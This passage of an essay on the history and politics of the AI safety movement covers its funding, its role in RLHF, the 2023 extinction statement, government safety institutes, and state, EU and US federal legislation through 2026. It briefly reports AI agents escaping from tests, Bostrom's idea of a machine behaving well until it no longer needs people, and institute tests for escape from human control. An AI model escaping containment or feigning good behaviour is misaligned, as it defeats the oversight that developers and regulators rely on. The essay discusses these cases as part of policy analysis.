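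A movement without a public following has little to threaten a company with. Campos and Schiff give the example of Henry Spira, an animal campaigner with very few resources who won changes from large firms. He ran hostile advertisements against companies such as Revlon while talking patiently with their staff. People in AI safety have talked with companies but haven't run hostile advertisements against them. They have also failed to ally with researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as biased software and want some of the same rules. Many in AI ethics regard talk of extinction as a distraction from those harms, while some in AI safety have treated the harms as too small to matter.

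The Fabians were also an elite, but they had the trade unions, and AI safety has no equivalent. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in Transformer, argues that the field warned of the danger before it had built a broad coalition to act on the warning.

### Did the movement speed up what it feared?

The favourable account of these careers is that people in AI safety, like the Fabians, worked inside the institutions they wanted to influence. A handful of companies make most of the important decisions about advanced AI, so people who wanted to influence those decisions had to work there. They gained access to the best models, which university researchers could not afford to train. They also set up safety teams and helped to write the safety policies that the companies later adopted. If powerful AI is coming anyway, as Altman had assumed in 2015, it is better for people who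 worry about it to work at the companies building it. Anthropic has always justified its existence this way.

Critics within the field reply that the people in the room also helped to build the machine. They have a good deal of evidence:

1. *Money.* Thiel, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy paid for DeepMind and OpenAI when both were young.
2. *Rivalry.* Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google. The founders of Anthropic came to distrust OpenAI. Each time, people who feared a race added another runner.
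3. *Technique.* A method that safety researchers invented made chatbots far more useful.

In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of teaching a machine a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. To teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, they had a person watch pairs of short clips of the robot and say which looked more like a backflip. A second program learned to predict those choices by giving each clip a score. A larger gap between two scores meant a higher predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring clip. The robot then practised whatever raised its score. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

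The researchers meant this as a step towards machines that do what people want. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger that was not. ChatGPT, which used the same method, came out that November and set off a rush of investment.

The usual reply to all three points is to ask what would have happened otherwise, which effective altruists call the counterfactual. Campos and Schiff report that defenders of the $30 million grant say OpenAI would have raised the money a little earlier or from someone else if Open Philanthropy had refused, and that the grant bought some say over OpenAI's approach to safety. Christiano argued similarly in 2023 that his method had made only a modest difference, because cruder ones would have done much of the same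 job.

These replies vary in strength. The grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had promised, but it was more than a fifth of the donations that OpenAI says it received. Still, Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so OpenAI was not short of investors for long. The argument that the company would have found the money elsewhere is weakest for DeepMind. In 2010 hardly any investor would have put money into a company that promised general AI, and Hassabis had spent a year planning how to approach the one who did.

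Google's behaviour before ChatGPT supports both sides. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and by 2021 the company had a capable chatbot, so the technology was coming even without OpenAI. But Google chose not to release the chatbot, and hurried to launch a rival only after ChatGPT became hugely popular. OpenAI probably brought the public race forward by a year or more, though it had much less effect on when the technology became possible.

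The people involved have not settled the question either. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, closed one of its main programmes because it could not tell whether the programme had done more good than harm. Euan McLean interviewed 17 people in the field for *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* (2024), and the mistakes they named included support for the leading AI companies.

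OpenAI's record suggests that these posts gave their holders little control. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, and Toner had once worked for Open Philanthropy. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. The directors did not say that they had acted over safety, so the episode is an imperfect test of how much control safety advocates had. Still, the directors' legal authority was of little use once the staff and the largest investor had sided with Altman. The following May, Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and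 went to Anthropic.

The Liberals disappointed the Fabians in a similar way in 1893, but the Fabians lost only time. For AI safety, the same method carried a risk the Fabians never faced, that it would make the companies more dangerous, so the benefits would have to be correspondingly larger to justify it. At Anthropic the benefits are at least plausible, because people who share the field's concerns run the company. At OpenAI they are much harder to find after 2023.

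### A rich constituency or a conflict of interest?

The neoliberals had wealthy supporters who stood to gain from their policies. AI safety now has wealthy supporters too, and much of their wealth depends on AI. Several of the field's main funders, or the people behind them, were early investors in Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Tallinn led its first investment round, announced in 2021. Moskovitz also invested, as did the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures) and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google whose foundation also pays for safety research. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, some of which will probably go to AI safety. Karnofsky, who once directed Open Philanthropy's grants, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei.

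None of this shows that anyone has acted in bad faith. Several of these donors cared about AI safety before they owned any AI shares. But their financial interests differ from those of the businessmen who backed Hayek and Friedman. A manufacturer who paid for a campaign against regulation would gain if it succeeded. An investor in Anthropic gains from research that makes AI more reliable, and might gain from rules that all of Anthropic's competitors must follow, but would lose a great deal if governments halted the development of more powerful systems.

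If donors' interests shaped the field, we would expect plenty of money for research and little for campaigns to stop AI. McAleese's count roughly fits this. PauseAI, ControlAI and the advocacy side of MIRI, which all want to halt or ban the most dangerous development, together had about 35 of the field's 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. Campos and Schiff suspect that ties with AI companies make funders reluctant to pay for anything too hostile to the industry. Another possible reason is that many people in the field sincerely think a halt is impossible or unwise, and would not work for these groups at any salary.

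There are also exceptions. Tallinn has supported MIRI for years and in 2023 signed a public call to pause training of the most powerful systems, despite his shares in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, which organised that call, got most of its money from cryptocurrency. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the institute coins that it valued at about $665 million.

Companies increasingly study the safety of their own products, and outsiders have few ways to check the results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is very small and only one person assessed it, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Even that would be low for research meant to show that something is safe. Public money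 could help, but the industry is involved in that too. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud-computing business are among the backers of the British government's Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that now totals £27 million, according to UK AISI, the government's AI Security Institute.

Rich supporters can also change their minds, which hurts a movement that has few of them. Thiel paid for Yudkowsky's early work. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports, from recordings of a September 2025 lecture, that he said this century's Antichrist would be someone who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Musk, who paid for the first large programme of safety research, founded his own AI company in 2023. Bankman-Fried's money vanished within a year. The trade unions that supported the Fabians' programme were far more dependable,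 because no single member could ruin them by leaving.

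## The 2023 extinction statement and the first government response

Before ChatGPT, people in AI safety had mostly tried to persuade researchers, donors and company founders, and hardly any politician needed an opinion on the subject. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users two months later.

Governments at first saw AI mainly as an economic opportunity. In a white paper on AI in March 2023, the British government briefly described existential risks as serious but unlikely. In April the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. A ministerial statement on the website Parallel Parliament (2023) gives the taskforce's original aim as helping Britain adopt the technology, and UKAuthority's *UK Government plans to set up AI Safety Institute* mentions an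 initial focus on public services. The White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed when a reporter asked her about Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die.

ChatGPT therefore made governments want an AI policy before it made them worry about catastrophe. By November 2023 British and American leaders were treating catastrophe as a risk they had to address too. The opening marker is 30 November 2022 because it records when ChatGPT was released, not when governments reacted.

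Unlike Friedman, who did not create stagflation, the AI safety movement had helped to cause its own opening. People in AI safety had funded OpenAI, worked there and invented the training method that made ChatGPT useful. The chatbot's release still counts as an outside event, since OpenAI released it for its own reasons.

### The pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton

The Future of Life Institute made the first attempt to use the moment with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. They also wanted new regulators, outside audits, legal liability for harm and official tracking of large concentrations of computing power. The institute's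 *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on sale.

More than 1,000 people had signed the letter when newspapers reported it a week later, and the total eventually reached 31,810. Elon Musk signed thirteen days after registering his own AI company, but few people at the leading companies did. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, credits the letter with starting a global debate, but no company paused.

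Hinton was harder to ignore. He had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for research on the neural networks that systems like ChatGPT use. At the start of May he announced that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers. He used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He had not come from LessWrong or effective altruism, and a minister who had never heard of Bostrom could see why his change of mind mattered.

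### Twenty-two words

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). They included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran the three leading AI companies, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him. The third winner, Yann LeCun of Meta, did not sign.

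The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia among the signatories. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, a sensible precaution because pranksters had added false names to the pause letter.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the sentence was so short because he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about what might go wrong and what to do about it. He thought a list of thirty proposals would dilute the message. He first showed the text to a few well-known scientists, including Hinton, and it then spread through the companies, where employees added their names. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to create "common knowledge", according to its preamble. A researcher who worries privately may assume that hardly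 anyone else does. Once hundreds of colleagues have signed the same sentence, each of them knows that the others worry too, and that the others also know this.

The organisers got these names by asking for very little. The sentence did not call for a pause, law, licence, budget or regulator, so an executive could sign it and go on training larger models. The pause letter had made a clear demand, and the heads of the leading companies would not sign it. By the test used for the programme marker, the statement named a problem but proposed no remedy.

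The Center for AI Safety (2023) later claimed that the statement had put extinction "firmly within the Overton window", the range of opinions people can express without seeming like cranks. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded that his government was "looking very carefully at this". In September, the president of the European Commission quoted the statement in full in her annual address.

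Official attitudes to existential risk from AI began to change before the statement, so the statement cannot have caused that change. On 23 May, a week before the statement, the White House published a research plan that mentioned existential risk from AGI. The next day Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and Downing Street's account of the meeting included existential threats. In a newsletter the following week, the Center for AI Safety cited the White House plan as a sign that official attitudes were changing. The statement probably made the new attitude easier to defend in public.

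### What governments did

In June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. He also chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the £100 million taskforce. Two months earlier Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". The government renamed the taskforce in September, and its work shifted from using AI to testing it for dangers. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* says the taskforce always aimed to evaluate and reduce risks, which is wrong about its early months.

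President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had yet used that much computing. Most of the order concerned other matters, including discrimination, privacy and jobs. The reporting duty was legally binding until Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

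The summit opened two days later at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a joint text. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and borrows the field's own vocabulary in referring to "alignment with human intent". The governments promised to share research and meet again, but accepted no binding duties. In a forum post, *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, one reader in the effective altruism community gave the wording about a B+. He was pleased with the list of countries and noted that the text did not mention extinction.

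On 2 November, the summit's second day, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised to continue the institute's funding every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. Its staff would test advanced models for four dangers: misuse, harm to society, weak security and loss of human control. They depended on companies for access to the models, would not certify any model as safe, and had no say over whether a company released one.

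The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes praise for the institute from Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and from Nick Clegg of Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement. The institute could not block the companies' products, which made it easier for them to welcome it.

The same week, the United States announced its own institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress later allowed it up to $10 million for its first year.

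### How the field reached officials

The links between AI safety and the British government are fairly well documented. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reported that Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI safety researcher, was part of the taskforce and that his non-profit was one of the government's technical partners for the summit. The Center for AI Safety describes itself as one of the main technical advisers on the summit's scientific sessions. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance work, is now the institute's vice-chair and has served as the prime minister's AI adviser, according to UK AISI.

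The movement's reading had also reached ministers. In her foreword to the paper that launched the institute, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, quoted I. J. Good, the mathematician who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good is an unlikely choice for anyone who has not read the literature on AI risk, though a civil servant may just have wanted a quotation from a Bletchley codebreaker.

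Some of the other alleged links are weaker. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) pointed out that a Sunak adviser was on leave from Entrepreneur First, an investment company that two of DeepMind's founders had put money into. That suggests closeness to DeepMind rather than to AI safety.

The best-documented route in Washington was a fellowship. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government offices, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In October 2023 Politico revealed that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Lazzaro's (2023) summary in Fortune. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reports that funded staff worked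 for all three senators whom the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had chosen to work with him on AI. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* reprints Open Philanthropy's reply that it was separate from Horizon and had no say in where fellows went.

Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* treats one of these placements as proof of direct influence. A fellow, Max Katz, joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and Schumer picked Heinrich the following year. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so he was an obvious choice anyway.

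Most of the evidence about the executive order comes from reporters. *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a Daily Beast article that relies on Politico, reports that the RAND Corporation heavily shaped the order and had taken $25 million from Open Philanthropy. RAND is a research organisation that advises the government, and its president, Jason Matheny, had once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

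If only government posts counted, as they could have for the Fabians, AI safety's permeation marker would move from 2017 to about 2023.

Officials gave other reasons. In her foreword, Donelan called ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and did not mention the extinction statement. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI while at Camp David and found plenty more to worry about. Politicians do not always know or admit what persuaded them, and few would credit a lobby.

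### What ChatGPT would have caused anyway

Some governments reacted to chatbots without any help from people in AI safety. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023. China brought in rules for chatbots that August, largely to control their political output. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and members of the European Parliament added duties for foundation models after ChatGPT appeared. Britain and the United States would almost certainly have done something without the AI safety field too.

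Without AI safety, governments would probably have spent public money on adoption and made new rules on privacy, copyright and false information. The British government's plans in April 2023 were much like this. By November it had put the same £100 million into a body that tests whether models can help to make weapons or escape human control. The field had already developed the method of testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and Christiano's non-profit had tried it on GPT-4. This change of purpose is the best evidence that the movement affected policy in 2023.

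A signatory made a similar distinction in a comment on *Statement on AI Extinction*, writing that ChatGPT had made it respectable to say that AI could be very capable, and that the statement had done the same for talk of extinction. Given the timing described above, he gives the statement too much credit, but he seems right that the two had different effects. This also fits Friedman's account of the free-market turn, in which events produce the reaction and ideas determine its form.

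### The objections, and the replies

The first serious objection came on the day of the statement. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that if the signatories believed present systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. Harms that were already happening should come first if the signatories believed the danger was distant and depended on some future breakthrough. They also expected people to do terrible things with AI long before any machine did them unprompted, and suspected that the rules the executives wanted would entrench the executives' own companies.

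The dilemma leaves out a middle position, that the danger might be ten years away and preparing for it might also take ten years. Bengio could hold this view comfortably, but it is harder for an executive, who has to add that his competitors would carry on if he stopped.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine Noema, argued that there would be plenty of warning. An AI system depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs. It could do without us only after somebody had automated mines, factories and shipping, and each of those steps would give us a chance to intervene. They added that, in the meantime, governments can pass only so many laws. The point about dependence is good, but it assumes that we would recognise the danger in time. Bostrom argued that a machine might behave well until it no longer needed us.

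Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres objected to the whole outlook. Gebru, a computer scientist, had lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. The pause letter cited that paper in its first footnote, and she and three of her co-authors publicly rejected the letter within days. With Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, she argued that the people building AGI and the people warning about it share a family of ideologies, which they call TESCREAL and trace back to eugenics. The first two letters stand for transhumanism and Extropianism. Gebru and Torres want engineers to give up on AGI and build systems that have a defined purpose and can be properly tested.

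The critics are right about much of AI safety's origins, since its founders met on the Extropians' email list. But Hinton and Bengio came from elsewhere, and the origin of a belief does not determine whether it is true. In practice, the critics' advice to stop building general systems has more in common with the pause letter than either side would like to admit.

Other critics suspected the statement was advertising, a possibility the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the same day. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, compared the executives to villains in *Scooby-Doo* who use a fake monster to distract people from their real crimes. That suspicion makes little sense for the scientists, because Hinton gave up a job at Google and Bengio had no chatbot to sell. It is stronger for the companies. In May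 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to license powerful models, and Time later found that OpenAI had been lobbying the European Union to soften its AI Act.

Hendrycks told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". His organisation, the Center for AI Safety, also tried to find common ground with the critics. In *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, it endorsed three ideas that researchers studying present harms already supported: legal liability for developers, closer scrutiny of how they build general-purpose models, and human oversight of automated decisions. In October Bengio, Hinton and others replied in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* that present and future harms often have the same causes and remedies. Unlike the extinction statement, their paper made demands, including that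 companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, and reported in 2025 that reading about existential risk did not make participants less concerned about immediate harms. Politicians, however, have limited time to address both. Biden's order covered both kinds of harm, but Sunak's summit concentrated on the most advanced systems, and more than 100 trade unions, charities and experts complained that it had shut out the people AI was already affecting.

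### Which earlier moment does 2023 resemble?

The elections of 1945 and 1979 are the worst match for 2023, because they brought to power governments that enacted much of what the Fabians and the free-market economists had demanded. A fair test for 2023 is whether governments adopted the measures listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause*, published that April, before they had done much.

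| Demand in April 2023 | What Britain and the United States had done by the end of the year |
|---|---|
| Outside audits and certification for some AI systems | Voluntary promises of testing |
| Regulation of access to computing power | A duty to report very large training runs in the US order; no limits |
| National AI agencies | Two institutes, neither of them a regulator |
| Liability for harm | No new law |
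| Measures against leaks of models | A duty in the US order to report how companies protected their largest models |
| More public money for safety research | Britain's £100 million, and a $20 million American research programme |
| Standards for AI-generated content | The US order called for guidance on labelling it |

AI safety had not reached adoption. Only the American reporting duties legally bound companies, and the pause, the demand that had made the institute famous, did not happen.

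By the report's markers, AI safety's counterpart to *Fabian Essays* is *Superintelligence*, published nine years before the extinction statement. The statement also made an alarming idea respectable, but it contained no programme, whereas *Fabian Essays* set out over a whole book what the essayists wanted. The statement's supporters were advising two governments within six months, while the Fabians had no access to ministers in 1889.

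The Nobel prizes of 1974 and 1976 are the best match. They came after the opening of 1973 and before the adoption of 1979, they changed nobody's legal duties, and they made a minority view harder to dismiss. Hinton and Bengio gave AI safety the same kind of authority, six months after its opening. (Hinton went on to win an actual Nobel prize, in physics, in 2024.)

The comparison is imperfect in two ways. Hayek and Friedman won their prizes as leaders of their own movement, and Friedman had a detailed policy on inflation, while Hinton and Bengio were already eminent when they joined the cause, and the one-sentence statement they signed proposed no policy. Politicians also faced less pressure over AI. British voters paid higher prices every week because of inflation, so no government could drop the issue. In 2023 most people who had used advanced AI had used it to write an email or do their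 homework, and a prime minister could have stopped pursuing extinction risk without losing many votes.

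## Laws, agreements and pauses from 2024 to 2026

The reporting duties in President Biden's executive order, AI safety's only binding gain of 2023, lasted less than fifteen months. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised the revocation, and a president can cancel a predecessor's order without anyone's consent. Three days later Trump signed a new order that put deregulation first, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

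The field had already failed to get a more ambitious law enacted in California. In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage, and the state could have sued them if such a disaster happened.

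Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, as did the Hollywood actors' union. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democrats in Congress opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so would have missed small models used in dangerous settings. That is true, but a bill that also covered small models would have had many more opponents.

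The two government institutes founded in November 2023 survived under other names. In February 2025 the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and gave more attention to crime and national security. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order Trump issued in September 2026, required officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The American institute has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Losing the word "safety" was a fairly small defeat for the field, because neither institute could block a product under its old name and the British one has since begun to fund alignment research.

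The summits that followed Bletchley moved in the same direction. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The French government named the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. There the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. India called its summit a year later the AI Impact Summit. More recently, some governments have changed their tone. Twenty of them and the European Union adopted "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in September 2026, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. The call, which is not a treaty, concerns the most advanced, or "frontier", models.

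Britain, which started the summits, has no law of this kind. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies that make the most powerful models, but by the autumn of 2026 its government had not introduced a bill.

### Second attempts in the American states

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended that companies disclose more, report incidents and let outsiders check their claims. Wiener put much of this into a milder bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

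SB 53's main duties apply to companies that train models above the 10^26 threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow what they publish. They must report a serious safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. The law also protects employees who report a danger. It drops the audits, the shutdown duty and the ban on releasing dangerous models. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very small for a company with billions in revenue. The published plans may matter more than the fines, because journalists, employees and courts can compare them with what a company does.

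New York also ended up with a weaker law than its legislators first passed. The RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after they agreed to drop the ban, cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million and bring the text close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give companies 72 hours to report an incident. The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general is already hiring lawyers for a unit that will enforce it.

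Illinois restored an audit requirement that California had dropped. Its AI Safety Measures Act requires frontier developers to undergo an annual audit, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). Mondaq's *AI* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of such models, and contrasts it with California and New York, which only require companies to disclose information. How strict the audits are will depend largely on who conducts them, since an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In September 2026 Newsom signed California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up ways to certify AI evaluators and register auditors.

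In Utah a Republican state representative, Doug Fiefia, proposed similar rules on safety plans and incident reports. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. His win suggests that a Republican can defy the White House on AI regulation and keep his career, though it does not show that Utah's Republicans want such regulation, because the result of a state primary depends on many things.

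Even a weak reporting law can be useful beyond its own state. Virginia's governor has told her officials to ask AI companies for the confidential reports they give to New York and the European Union, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). She wants the reports partly to prepare for AI systems that build their own successors, a possibility I. J. Good raised in 1965.

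### The European Union's powers

The European Union has the strongest law, the AI Act, adopted in 2024. It sets special duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Providers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce "systemic risks", protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The code of practice that explains how to comply, which Bengio helped write, lists loss of human control among the systemic risks.

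The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now inspect a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The largest companies could therefore face fines of more than a billion euros.

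The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026, when it sent companies formal questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions was about safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, which copyright holders want to see. Authors and publishers therefore wanted rules for these models too, and they may have had more influence in Brussels than people in AI safety.

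On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). It has not yet done so. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about incidents in which their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from tests. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some of these incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

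All this could be much less useful if the Act covers only models already on the market, as some lawyers think. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of a test and affects the European market. That broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This matters because the founders of AI safety feared that a machine might take control before anyone had sold it. California's law covers this case a little better, since large developers must summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

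The Act has so far survived industry opposition. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and later, but has not changed the duties for general-purpose models.

### Will Congress override the states?

The Trump administration and much of the technology industry want a single national rule to replace the states' laws, which American lawyers call pre-emption. They have tried several routes:

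- *July 2025.* The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- *December 2025.* Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money.
- *June 2026.* Two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, published a draft that would have frozen state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze.
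- *July 2026.* The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, proposed to declare that existing federal rules already override state laws that conflict with them.

None of these had become a statute by the end of November, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. But Colorado narrowed its AI law before a court or Congress made it do so. The state passed a broad law in 2024, mainly against discrimination, and replaced it in May 2026 with one that mostly requires companies to notify people. Musk's AI company and the Justice Department had sued over the original, but no judge had yet ruled.

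Matt Schruers, who runs a trade group for technology companies, argues that fifty sets of rules are expensive, especially for small businesses. This is a fair complaint about state AI laws in general, and his group counted 131 of them in 2025 alone. It has less force against the frontier laws, because two of these laws are nearly identical and they apply to very few companies, none of them small.

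Congress's main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main duties as risk management, independent audits and incident reports. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for risk disclosure, audits or incident reporting, which California, New York and Illinois all regulate. The field would get a national version of its state laws but could lose the right to improve on them.

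The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte had not agreed to this by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also make companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI. It may not become law, because the Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the number needed to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto it.

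In October Anthropic, the AI company closest to the movement, circulated a draft bill in Congress that offered less than the movement's own lobbyists were asking for. The bill would override some state laws, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. The government could ask a court to block a model only if the model posed "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought this might make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic then promised to change the wording on state laws and to reconsider the thresholds.

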